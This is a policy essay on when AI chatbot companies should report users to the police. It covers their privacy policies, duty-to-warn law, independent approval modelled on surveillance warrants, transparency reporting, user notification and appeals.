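OpenAI's lead depends on which of its documents governs reports to the police. Its safety notice limits reports to cases of imminent physical danger to others, but its later privacy policy also allows it to share data with governments to protect rights and property. Cheon and colleagues gave priority to the safety notice because it deals specifically with reports to the police. If the privacy policy takes priority instead, no company has narrowed its grounds to physical danger. The researchers first read the broader terms as still in force, and had to redo seven judgements after adopting the opposite rule. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to its privacy policy stating that the safety notice governs these reports.

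On either reading, no company requires an identifiable target or lists the facts that lead to a report. None promises to tell the user afterwards, though five of the six have a general policy of notifying users when a government asks for their data. Users of those five can therefore expect notice if the police request a chat, but not if the company volunteers it.

Companies' written policies may protect users less than their practices do. Anthropic doesn't promise in any of its documents that a person will review a chat before the company reports it, although the Florida arrest report describes such a review. Users still can't rely on this safeguard, because the company could drop it at any time.

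### Whether the law should require reports

Supporters of a legal duty usually start with *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist had the campus police detain him, but they soon let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

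The parallel with Tumbler Ridge is that people confide in chatbots much as they do in therapists, and the company may be the only one to know of a danger. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Anat Lior for a narrow duty of this kind, which courts would apply case by case. But a reviewer lacks a therapist's clinical training and, unlike most therapists, has never met the person. The reviewer works from a transcript that software picked out of millions.

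*Tarasoff* also supports calling the police less directly than people assume, because the psychologist did call them and the case was about protecting the victim. A company that followed *Tarasoff* by warning a potential victim directly could violate the Stored Communications Act, whose emergency exception covers disclosure only to government bodies.

Some evidence suggests that duties to warn can backfire. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and found that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients raised homicides by about 5 percent. He suggested that these patients might avoid treatment, or that therapists might avoid treating them. One study of therapists can't establish that reporting chatbot users would have the same effect, but the risk is serious because a user can stop confiding in ChatGPT more easily than a patient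 can leave a therapist.

British Columbia is trying to establish a duty to report through the courts. In a negligence lawsuit filed in California in September, the province claims that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the killings. No court has tested the allegations. The province has to overcome the general American rule that nobody has to warn strangers about what a third person may do unless a special relationship creates a duty. It also has to show that the call would have made a difference. Families of victims have brought similar claims. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of them, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are.

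If the province wins, companies could face huge damages for staying silent and very little for a mistaken report, which would give them a strong incentive to report more people. A regulator could weigh missed reports against mistaken ones, whereas a court hearing a negligence case starts from a death and considers whether the company should have acted to prevent it.

Canadian experts disagree about what kind of regulation to adopt. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes argue that Canada should bring consumer chatbots under an online harms law immediately. Companies would have to assess risks, publish their safety procedures and answer to an independent regulator. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, disagrees in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*.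 He points out that the earlier bill, C-63, excluded private messages and did not generally require companies to search for harmful content. The justice department had relied on both limits to argue that the bill was compatible with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Finding dangerous users would mean analysing private chats, which those limits were meant to avoid.

The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Owen and Hayes also caution against prioritising reports to the police, because this would raise privacy concerns and neglect how companies design their products. Geist wants a separate transparency law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. Neither position supports a rule that companies must report every threat they find.

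The federal government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists these duties for chatbot companies above a size that regulations would set:

- They must reduce the risk that the chatbot produces harmful content or behaves harmfully, for example by encouraging suicide or posing as a doctor.
- They must take emergency measures in crisis situations.
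- They must publish a digital safety plan.
- They must protect children, including through age checks that limit their exposure to pornography.

A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the law, with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. The bill has had its first reading in the House of Commons and would need two more there and three in the Senate.

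Most of these duties concern what the chatbot does, whereas the argument after Tumbler Ridge was about what a user might do. Torys lists no general duty to report dangerous users to the police. The phrase "emergency measures" could include one, depending on how the bill's final text and regulations define it. If it does, the regulations should make the threshold for reporting public and require a person to decide whether to report. A duty to publish a threshold and follow it is easier to justify than an open-ended duty to report, since it would limit both failures to report and excessive reporting.

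### A checklist for one ambiguous message

The woman who asked ChatGPT how to "get rid of" her sister's ex "for good" is a fair test of when to report a user to the police without a request. In the first version of her case, a classifier flags her message, and the reviewer sees that she asked about restraining orders two messages earlier. In the second, she writes the next day that a judge has refused the order, that her brother's shotgun is in her car and that she will be waiting when the ex gets home at six.

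| Question for the reviewer | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone other than the user die or be badly hurt? | Possibly, on one reading | Yes |
| Which facts, apart from tone, suggest a real plan? | None | A weapon, a place and a time |
| Is it clear who is in danger? | Yes, though she gives no name | Yes |
| Is it likely to happen soon? | Nothing suggests so | This evening |
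| Would something less drastic work? | Yes; ChatGPT can ask what she means and explain restraining orders | No; a ban would leave her with the gun |
| Does the company have a stake in the case? | No | No |
| Who should hear about it? | Nobody | The police who can reach the house before six |
| What is the least they need? | Nothing | Her name, any location data and the messages about the gun and her plan |
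| What happens next? | The reviewer dismisses the flag and the company deletes it | The company records its reasons and sets a date for telling her |

In the harder, intermediate case, she mentions the shotgun but says nothing about waiting for him. The reviewer sees evidence of a grievance and a weapon but no sign of a plan, and a brother with a shotgun is unremarkable in the countryside. This does not meet the exception that Cheon and colleagues propose, because nothing yet shows preparation or an intention to attack. A specialist should read the conversation within the hour, while ChatGPT tries to calm her and points her to help for her sister. The specialist should also write down which further fact would justify a call to the police, so that the next reviewer doesn't have to start again at half past five.

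## Placing independent approval inside a company's monitoring

Everyone who decides what to do about the woman with the shotgun works for the same company. They may be careful people, but their employer fears being blamed for a killing, and she can't argue her side because she doesn't know that anyone is reading. Surveillance law deals with this problem by requiring someone outside the investigation to approve the surveillance first.

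Detectives who want to tap a suspected smuggler's phone have to explain in writing why they need the tap, which stops some weak requests before anyone else sees them. The judge who reads the request gains nothing from an arrest and can refuse. The papers stay on file, so an inspector can later compare what the detectives promised with what they did. A company can easily make its reviewers write down their reasons and keep the record. Independence and a real power to refuse are much harder to create, since the company pays everyone involved.

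### Approval in Britain, the United States and Strasbourg

The British system is known as the *double lock*. A minister, or for some powers a police chief, decides that surveillance is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve the decision before it takes effect. The commissioner applies the principles that courts use to review government decisions and must give written reasons for a refusal.

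The commissioners, who work for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), considered 3,059 applications for targeted interception warrants in 2024 and refused one, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). IPCO's trained staff, who are not judges, decide most requests for communications data, such as records of who called whom. They received 329,098 of those requests that year.

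The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court also approves whole programmes. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* explains that the court approved yearly certifications rather than a separate order for each target. These certifications set out the categories of intelligence the agencies could collect, along with their rules for choosing targets, searching the results and protecting Americans whose messages they picked up.

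The court can refuse a programme. In February 2025 it reviewed a new certification on drug trafficking and found that two agencies' rules for keeping and searching data did not protect Americans enough. The government tightened the rules and the court approved them in April, according to the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies (ODNI, 2025). That one objection changed how both agencies would handle information about Americans throughout the programme.

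Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, and in November its supporters were still trying to revive it through a defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). But the court had renewed the certifications on 17 March, and the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, says they remain valid until March 2027. An approval can therefore outlast the law that allowed it, so a company's approver should make each approval lapse when the policy behind it changes.

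In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights required the independent body to know the categories of search term but did not require it to approve every term. For a chatbot company, the nearest equivalent to a category of search terms is a classifier category, such as threats to kill or requests for help with a biological weapon.

Approving categories does little to limit monitoring if the categories are too broad. British bulk warrants list the "operational purposes" for which analysts may examine the material. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office reports that the agencies rely on the full range of purposes in the vast majority of these warrants and have never applied to modify one. It was satisfied that the purposes met the legal test but is discussing with the government whether they should be more specific. A company that asked for approval to look for "harm" would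 create the same problem.

### Where approval could sit

A company could seek approval at several points between switching on a classifier and the prosecution of a user. The workload differs enormously. In the earlier example of a service with 100 million weekly users, software flags 100,090 people a week and reviewers refer 1,081 of them to the police. An approver who spends 30 minutes on each case and works 40 hours a week can decide 80 cases, so:

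approvers needed = cases per week ÷ 80

| Point of approval | Cases per week | Full-time approvers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before a new classifier category goes live | Usually none | Less than one, even at several days per category |
| Before a person reads a flagged chat | 100,090 | About 1,250 |
| Before a referral to the police | 1,081 | About 14 |
| After an emergency referral | Up to 1,081 | Up to 14 |
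| Before a referred chat is used to punish the user for writing it | Only cases that reach a prosecutor | Judges in the ordinary courts |

Britain's 13 judicial commissioners each work 80 days a year for IPCO. If they spent all of that time deciding whether to approve flags, at 30 minutes each, they would decide about 16,600 a year. The example produces that many in 28 hours. The company should therefore seek approval for rules at the early stages and for individual cases at the later ones.

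Before a new classifier category goes live, the approver should see what the classifier looks for, its error rates in each major language, who will read the flags and how long the company will keep them. If the approver made the company cut the example classifier's false positive rate tenfold before launch, about 90,000 people a week would be spared human review. The approval should last a year at most, and the company should need a new one if it changes the classifier's purpose or lowers its threshold.

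**Before a person reads a flagged chat.** Besides the added workload, an approver would usually have to read the chat to decide whether anyone may read it, because the chat itself is the evidence. Two strangers would then read the user's messages instead of one. By contrast, a judge who approves a phone tap reads the detectives' evidence rather than the calls.

Requiring independent approval before a search makes sense for a few especially intrusive kinds of search. In Britain, analysts need a separate warrant before they search bulk-intercepted material for the content of messages from someone known to be in the British Isles. Commissioners approved 104 such warrants in 2024. Since that year, analysts have also needed a commissioner's approval to search the material for confidential journalistic material or a journalist's source, which they received eight times. A company could likewise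 require approval before its staff open a journalist's or a lawyer's chats, or read a user's whole history.

Staff should state in the request how far back they want to look. When MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, was requesting stored data from American companies, some companies held little more than contact lists, while others could return years of messages. IPCO made MI5 state the period covered by each request, because a commissioner could not otherwise judge whether the request was proportionate.

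A company with 100 million users could afford fourteen independent approvers to check referrals before they go to the police. For comparison, IPCO's whole budget for 2025–26 is £15.31 million, and it oversees about 600 public authorities. If the approvers rejected 90 percent of the mistaken referrals and 5 percent of the correct ones, the police would receive 77 correct reports and 100 mistaken ones. This would raise the share of correct reports from 7.5 percent to 43 percent, but the police would not be told about four people who are planning violence. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because approvers who read the same transcript as the reviewers are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

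A check on referrals would not have helped in Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's leaders decided against a referral and an approver would never have seen the case. A company's approver should therefore also hear cases in which a reviewer recommends a report and a manager rejects it, even though judges who approve warrants don't need to consider searches that detectives chose not to make.

In the United States, slow approval could also undermine the referral's legal basis. A company that waits three days for permission would find it harder to argue that the case was an emergency under the Stored Communications Act. The approver would have to answer within an hour or two, unless Congress wrote a separate rule for dangers that are serious but not immediate.

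If a conversation indicates that a woman with a shotgun will be waiting outside a house at six, the company should call the police first and have the decision reviewed afterwards. British law treats urgent surveillance warrants similarly. A commissioner must review an urgent warrant within three working days of its issue. If the commissioner refuses to approve it, the surveillance must stop, and the commissioner can order the collected material to be destroyed.

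A company's reviewer can't undo a police visit, but can make the company restore the user's account, correct its records and tell the police in writing that the report was a mistake. Three working days is a sensible limit here too. The reviewer should also check whether the case really was urgent, because people overuse fast procedures. In Britain, the share of communications data requests marked for an answer within six working hours more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, to 25 percent. IPCO found that some authorities were misusing this marking, and after it intervened the share fell to 18 percent by November.

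Cheon and colleagues model their proposal for court review on an American law that encourages people to seek treatment for drug and alcohol problems by barring prosecutors from using a patient's records against the patient without a court order or consent. They want a similar check before the state punishes someone for the chat itself. The court could examine whether the danger was serious and imminent, whether the target was identifiable, whether a person made the decision to refer the case, and whether the user did anything beyond typing.

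In the Florida case, a judge would want to know whether the woman really had the new gun she wrote about. The proposal would not give chats immunity, so if the police found that she had stolen the gun, prosecutors could use the chat as evidence of the theft under the ordinary rules.

A trial court decides whether the defendant broke the law on threats, and it has no particular reason to ask whether the company should have passed on her words. This is a reply to prosecutors, who could object that a criminal court already protects her. Cheon and colleagues accept that a general-purpose chatbot differs from a treatment clinic, so the comparison doesn't prove that chats deserve the same protection. Still, this approval is the easiest to justify because it needs no new institution, applies to few cases, and can't delay a rescue, since the danger has passed by then. Legislatures would have to create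 it, because a company loses control of a chat once the police have it.

### Who should approve

Judges are the obvious choice for approving punishment, but they have no procedure for approving a company's classifier. An American judge cannot issue a warrant to a company that wants to read messages on its own service. Legislators could create a procedure for approving classifiers, but judges would need technical help to assess the error rates. IPCO gets such help from a panel of technology experts, whose members join inspections.

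A regulator is better suited to decisions about categories of monitoring than to urgent individual cases. The GDPR already requires a company to consult its data protection authority before it starts processing that would remain high-risk despite safeguards. The authority normally has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and it can restrict or ban the processing. That timescale is reasonable for reviewing a new classifier, but too slow for responding to a threat due to be carried out the same evening.

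In the United States, if a government regulator decided which signs of danger a company should look for, a defendant could argue that the scan had become a government search. That argument would be weaker if the regulator could only veto categories that the company proposed, although no court seems to have tested such an arrangement.

An outside panel could work faster. The nearest existing example is Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions on whether particular posts should stay up. Meta funds it through a trust, so the company cannot simply stop paying its members after an unwelcome ruling. But the board selects a small number of cases and usually takes weeks to decide each. A panel for police referrals would need members on call day and night, including some who can assess threats and some who speak the users' languages.

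An internal officer is the quickest option and has the easiest access to the evidence. The GDPR's data protection officer is a partial model. This officer reports to the highest level of management and takes no instructions on how to do the job, and the company may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. A data protection officer only advises, so an officer who approves referrals would also need a veto. The approving officer would have to stay out of the investigation, for the same reason that the Estonian prosecutor in *Prokuratuur* could not approve access to phone records in her own case.

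Even with these protections, the officer still works alongside the company's staff and depends on it for a career. It is therefore best for the officer to make urgent decisions and for an outside panel to review them within three working days. The panel should decide any case in which the company or its staff are the target, as in San Francisco and South Korea, unless the decision cannot wait. De Mello Barreto suggests that independent boards could also review patterns of monitoring to stop it from spreading to new purposes. This would be useful because reviewing cases one at a time would not show that a programme had grown.

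### Whether approvers become rubber stamps

Critics have long accused the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of approving whatever the government asks for. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court had rejected only 21 applications in roughly forty years, then denied 26 in full and 50 in part in 2017. Some of the increase probably comes from a change in counting. The older figures counted final applications. Since a 2015 law, the court system has published its own figures, which count from the draft proposal stage and include proposals the government withdraws after learning that the court will refuse them.

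The report that the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) sent to Congress gives both sets of figures for 2025. Set beside IPCO's numbers, they show how much depends on the method:

| What is counted | Cases | Refused in full | Changed, partly refused or sent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| US court, final applications for electronic surveillance, 2025 | 250 | 0 | 8 |
| US court, proposed applications for surveillance or searches, 2025 | 257 | 3 | 97 |
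| UK commissioners, targeted interception, 2024 | 3,059 | 1 | No separate figure |
| IPCO staff, communications data decisions, 2024 | 320,539 | 65 | 29,129 |

The American court approved every final application but refused or changed 39 percent of proposals. IPCO's staff rejected about 1 request in 5,000 but sent back 9 percent, most often because the applicant had not shown that the data were necessary. The British commissioners asked for more information in 93 cases across all their powers and approved most of them after receiving an adequate answer or a revised application.

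These figures are good evidence that approvers do more than sign, but weaker evidence that they stop surveillance that shouldn't happen, because a modification can be anything from a corrected date to a much narrower search. A high approval rate is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the commissioners defer to ministers or that officials have learned not to submit bad applications.

The same approval rate would be much more worrying at a chatbot company. British officials usually apply for an interception warrant because they already suspect someone, whereas in the example 1,000 of the 1,081 people the company wants to report are harmless. An approver who let nearly all of those reports through would be failing. But the approver shouldn't aim to approve only the reports on the other 81 people (7.5 percent), because some reports about harmless people are still reasonable on the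 facts available.

A company can test its approvers by mixing invented cases with real ones. If half of the invented chats clearly fail the published criteria and an approver accepts most of those, that approver is a rubber stamp, whatever their overall approval rate. The invented cases should also include some realistic dangers, because an approver who refuses everything would be just as useless.

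### Delay, secrecy and the company's own data

The objection about delay is strongest when a threat is hours away, but review after the company has acted largely answers it. In less urgent cases, the companies' own delays weaken the objection. Anthropic took four days to report the man in San Francisco who had threatened its chief executive, and an outside approver could have considered the case in that time. IPCO's staff aim to decide ordinary communications data requests within six working days, and more pressing ones by the end of the next working day. The authorities handle the most urgent requests themselves, without sending them to IPCO's staff.

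Secrecy causes more lasting problems, because an approver usually hears only from the people who want the surveillance and depends on them for documents. In July 2024 Britain's Foreign Secretary refused to show the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) some assessments cited in applications for overseas operations, arguing that the assessments were outside its remit. No one had refused IPCO a document before. It used its legal powers to make a formal request, and a new Foreign Secretary handed the documents over in September. A company's approver needs the same power to decide which documents are relevant, written into a contract if no statute provides it.

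The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can appoint an outside lawyer or expert (an *amicus curiae*) to offer a view independent of the government's. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* must include the number of these appointments. A company could appoint someone to argue for users whenever its approver considers a new classifier category. There would rarely be time to do this for individual referrals.

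Approvers should also publish their reasoning on general questions. ODNI released redacted versions of both rulings on the drug certification in August 2025, four months after the final approval. But publication can come too late to be useful. The American Prospect reported that in spring 2026 Congress was debating whether to renew Section 702 while an opinion from the court on the programme remained classified. A company has less reason to delay, because it can explain why an approver allowed a classifier without revealing the exact words that trigger it.

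The last objection is that a company doesn't need anyone's permission to look at data on its own service, which is largely true under American law. De Mello Barreto points out that companies now decide such matters case by case, based on their own readings of their privacy policies and the emergency rules, and argues that clear legal limits could protect users better. The objection is weaker in Europe, where the GDPR requires a company to justify what it does with personal data wherever it stores them.

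The objection also weakens as the consequences for the user grow. A company that scans for phishing is protecting its own service, and requiring outside approval before it blocks each scam would be excessive. Reporting someone to the police goes well beyond running the service, since it can bring armed officers to somebody's door. If a company can arrange independent approval at only one point before the police become involved, it should require approval for the decision to refer a case to them.

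## Publishing figures, notifying users and allowing outside inspection

An approver can refuse a bad referral, but only if the company submits it for approval. Other people can check the monitoring afterwards. Published figures let the public judge a monitoring programme as a whole, notices let the people affected object, and inspections let outsiders compare the company's account with its records.

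### How transparency reports began

Google started publishing the number of government demands for user data in 2010. Its first figures, for the second half of 2009, showed 3,580 demands from the United States and 3,663 from Brazil. Few companies followed until June 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the National Security Agency could take data directly from the servers of Google, Microsoft and others. The companies denied it, and publishing figures let them show how few customers the demands affected. Facebook, Yahoo and Apple published their first reports within six months.

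American companies at first had to leave national security demands, the ones people most wanted to know about, out of their published figures. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* explains that the government agreed to allow some figures on these demands in 2014, after Microsoft and others went to court. Congress later wrote the arrangement into the USA FREEDOM Act.

Companies may publish the number of national security demands they receive only as a range, and to use a narrower range they must give less detail or wait longer. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reports between 0 and 249 demands of all kinds, so a reader can't tell whether it received none or 249. Anthropic uses ranges of 100 but has to wait a year to publish them, and its latest figure is 0 to 99 for 2024. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact numbers, but in 2023 a federal appeals court upheld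 the restriction.

The number of orders is also a poor measure of how many people they affect. In the first half of 2025, Microsoft had fewer than 500 orders for content under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and they affected at least 33,500 accounts, an average of at least 67 per order.

### What the companies publish now

The figures below on government demands cover July to December 2025. The figures on child abuse reports and bans cover January to June 2026 and come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and Anthropic's Transparency Hub.

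| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft (all consumer services) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government demands | 309 | 22 | 27,412 |
| Share that led to disclosure | 68% | 41% | 66% |
| Accounts | 392 (data disclosed) | 63 (named in demands) | Not on its summary page |
| Emergency requests | 10, of which 1 led to disclosure | 0 | Not on its summary page |
| Child abuse reports | 126,597 | 15,079 | Not on its summary page |
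| Accounts banned | Not on its summary page | 11.4 million | Not on its summary page |

The companies' figures are hard to compare. OpenAI counts the accounts whose data it disclosed, while Anthropic counts the accounts that governments asked about. Microsoft's total includes Outlook, Xbox and Skype, and Google's totals include services such as Gmail and YouTube, so they don't show how many demands concerned Copilot or Gemini.

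The share of demands that led to disclosure is also ambiguous, because a low share may mean that a company resists weak demands or only that it has little data. Microsoft reports the two separately. It rejected 21 percent of consumer demands and found no data for another 13 percent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also wants companies to count bulk orders separately, since a single order could cover thousands of users.

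Government demands to OpenAI are growing fast, from 71 in the second half of 2024 to 309 in the second half of 2025 and 794 in the first half of 2026. They are still few compared with the child abuse reports OpenAI sends, which outnumbered them by about 160 to one in that last period.

Transparency reports were developed to show what governments ask of companies, but companies initiate most AI monitoring themselves. The summary pages of these three companies don't show how many users each company reported to the police over threats of violence, how many people's chats its staff read, or how often its classifiers are wrong. Microsoft says it occasionally reports people who seem about to hurt themselves or someone else, but doesn't say how many.

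The Florida arrest case would not appear anywhere in Anthropic's figures as they are now laid out, unless the police later demanded more data. The company's "emergency requests" are requests from the police, and nobody had asked for the woman's messages.

Child abuse reports are the exception, and Anthropic breaks them down. Of the 15,079 reports, about 84 percent came from matching uploads with known images and 13 percent from a classifier that looks for new ones. Only 193 concerned matters such as grooming, trafficking or imminent danger to a child.

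### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act makes companies publish figures about their own decisions too. Companies that host users' content, except small ones, must report at least once a year on what they removed or restricted, what complaints they received and how they used automated tools. The report must include indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible error rate.

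Legislators designed these duties for services such as social networks, and the duties fit chatbots awkwardly. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT and its search function among the services covered. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, and the company complains that the official templates do not always suit a service like this.

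A report can follow the required format and still give readers little information. OpenAI's report for 2024 stated, under a heading about the possible rate of error, that a new moderation model had scored 42 percent better than the old one on an internal test. Readers can't work out from this how often either model is wrong. OpenAI's 2025 report states that the company received no orders from EU countries, but it counts only orders issued under two particular articles of the Act, so a police demand under another law would not be included.

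On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties that follow, such as assessing and reducing the risks its service poses to fundamental rights and public security. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI will also need independent audits and must give approved researchers access to data.

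It is unclear how far these duties apply to ordinary chats. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. OpenAI would then have to assess how its own monitoring affects users' privacy, and an auditor would check its work. On a narrower reading, the strictest rules would cover a question about train times that ChatGPT looks up online, but not a conversation about somebody's suicidal thoughts that involves no search.

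The Act requires companies to report certain suspected crimes to the authorities, but even on the broader reading, its list of figures to be published does not include the number of those reports.

### A table that outsiders could use

To judge proportionality, an outsider needs to know what happens to users at each stage, from the scan to the outcome of a police report. A company could publish the following about one classifier. The figures come from the first version of the earlier example, in which 100 of 100 million weekly users are planning serious violence.

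| Figure to publish | One week | What an outsider can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Users whose chats the software checked | 100,000,000 | The scan covers everyone |
| Users flagged | 100,090 | About 1 user in 1,000 |
| Users whose chats a person read | 100,090 | Every flag leads to human review |
| Flags that reviewers dismissed | 99,009 | About 99% of the reading led to no report |
| Users reported to the police | 1,081 | About 1 user in 92,500 |
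| Reports that proved correct | 81 | 7.5% of reports |
| Reports that proved mistaken | 1,000 | About 12 for each correct report |
| Planners missed (estimate) | 19 | The software missed 10 and reviewers missed 9 |

A real company would know the first five figures exactly but not the last three. It would rely on the police to tell it what they found, so it should add a row for reports whose outcome it never learned. It can estimate how many planners it misses by running invented chats through the system and by checking, after an attack, whether the attacker had an account.

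Now suppose the company publishes only the total, 1,081 referrals. Its supporters could call that vigilance and its critics could call it mass surveillance, and the number would not help anyone decide between them. Two companies that each announce 181 referrals might be doing very different work:

| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 181 | 181 |
| Correct | 81 | 14 |
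| Mistaken | 100 | 167 |
| Share correct | 45% | 7.7% |

A change over time is just as hard to interpret. If a company's referrals fell from 1,081 to 181 a week, its reviewers might be making 900 fewer mistaken referrals, or the company might have raised its threshold and stopped reporting 67 of the 81 people who were planning violence. If the total also included child abuse reports, tens of thousands of image reports would hide any change in the number of reports about violence.

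The share of correct reports can also mislead if a company publishes it alone. A company can raise that share most easily by reporting only people whose guilt is obvious, so it has to publish the estimate of missed planners as well. Other useful figures include the time between a flag and a report, the number of users told afterwards, and separate results for each major language.

Telling attackers that the software catches 90 percent of planners doesn't reveal which words it looks for. Companies worried that such a table would help attackers therefore have a reason to keep the detection rules secret, but not the results. Small numbers are a more serious problem. A single referral in Iceland might identify someone, so the company should combine small countries or publish a range.

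Embarrassment is probably the bigger obstacle. The first company to admit to 1,000 mistaken police reports a week would look far worse than competitors that publish nothing. Legislators could solve this by making every large company publish its figures at the same time, as the EU has done for false positives in voluntary scanning for child abuse material.

### Telling people once the danger has passed

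In *Klass*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the authorities may sometimes never tell a person that they were under surveillance. A threat can last for years or even decades after the surveillance ends, and a notice could reveal how an intelligence service works. But the Court also recognised that people have little chance of challenging surveillance in court unless they are told about it.

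In *Zakharov*, the Court held that Russia's remedies for tapping were ineffective because people who wanted to complain had to prove that a tap had taken place, yet the authorities did not notify them at any stage. Someone would usually learn of a tap only if prosecutors used the recordings as evidence.

The EU's Court of Justice has a firmer rule for data held by companies. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it held that authorities that obtain phone records must notify the people affected as soon as doing so can no longer jeopardise the investigation. *Landeck* applied similar reasoning to searches of seized phones.

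OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft make a similar promise to tell users when a government demands their data, with exceptions for legal bans and emergencies. Microsoft may also withhold notice if somebody has hacked the account, since the message might reach the hacker. In civil cases, OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before it discloses anything "where legally possible and appropriate", which leaves it some discretion.

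Companies often cannot keep these promises because a court forbids the notice. In the second half of 2025, secrecy orders accompanied 32 percent of the American demands that Microsoft received, 1,823 in all. Once such an order expires, Microsoft tells the user about the demand unless exceptional circumstances remain, but the law bars it from ever revealing an order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Every company could usefully publish how many users it told before disclosure, how many it told later and how many it never told.

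Cheon and colleagues found that no company promises to notify users whom it reports on its own initiative. Notice is particularly valuable in these cases. In the example, 1,000 of the 1,081 notices would go to harmless people. Their complaints would be the best independent evidence of where the system goes wrong, but the company has little desire to invite them.

A sensible policy would set a date for the notice, perhaps 90 days after the report, and allow a delay only for a specific reason:

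- The police state in writing that a notice would harm a continuing investigation.
- The notice could endanger somebody, such as the ex-partner of the woman with the shotgun.
- It would expose a person who had warned the company about the user.

The company's independent approver should decide on any delay and set a new date. Fear of bad publicity would not be a valid reason for delay. The notice should identify the messages that led to the report, state what the company disclosed and to whom, and explain how to complain.

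Under the GDPR, users in the EU can ask a company for a copy of their personal data without waiting for a notice, and the copy should include flags and risk scores. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a company must normally name the actual recipients of the data if the user asks. The ruling is less helpful for finding out about disclosures to the police, because the GDPR's definition of a recipient excludes public authorities that receive data for a particular inquiry.

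### Appeals and complaints

The most common remedy is an appeal against a ban. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans. The share of appeals that succeed has more than tripled in a year:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

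The software may be making more mistakes, or the people who handle appeals may have become better at spotting them. The mix of bans may also have changed, since the total includes both people who used Claude from an unsupported country and people who asked for something dangerous. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of bans and reversals for each type of violation.

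Reversals also don't measure how many bans were wrong. If only the 42,000 reversed bans were mistaken, the error rate would be about 0.4 percent. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, there would be 1.2 million mistakes. The second figure is probably too high, since fraudsters with many accounts have little reason to appeal, but some innocent users don't appeal either.

Where the Digital Services Act's rules for online platforms apply, users can complain to the company free of charge for at least six months after a ban, and the company cannot leave the decision on the complaint entirely to software. Users can then take the dispute to an independent body, although its decision does not bind the company. OpenAI says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" in this way. A ban over private chats may fall outside these rules, because they deal mainly with content that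 users share.

An appeal against a ban also does not address most monitoring. A user cannot appeal against a stranger reading her chats if she never learns that it happened. Getting her account back does not remove the original flag or correct what the company told the police. Both should happen automatically when an appeal succeeds.

Complaints to a data protection authority can go further. In the EU, an authority can investigate at no charge to the user, order the company to delete data or stop processing it, and fine it. The user can separately ask a court for compensation.

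The main drawback is delay. In May 2023, the office of Canada's federal privacy commissioner closed a complaint about ChatGPT and opened a wider investigation with the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. They published their findings three years later, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The complaint led four regulators to examine how a whole service handled personal information, which an appeal against an account ban could not have done. But three years is too long for someone who has lost an account or been visited by the police.

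### British Columbia's investigation of OpenAI

Regulators also need documents, which can be hard to get, as in the Tumbler Ridge case. After news reports linked ChatGPT to the killings, British Columbia's information and privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information about its policies and practices and about ChatGPT's interactions with the attacker. The company did not comply, according to Noovo Info's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The commissioner's office opened an investigation in June 2026 and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information.

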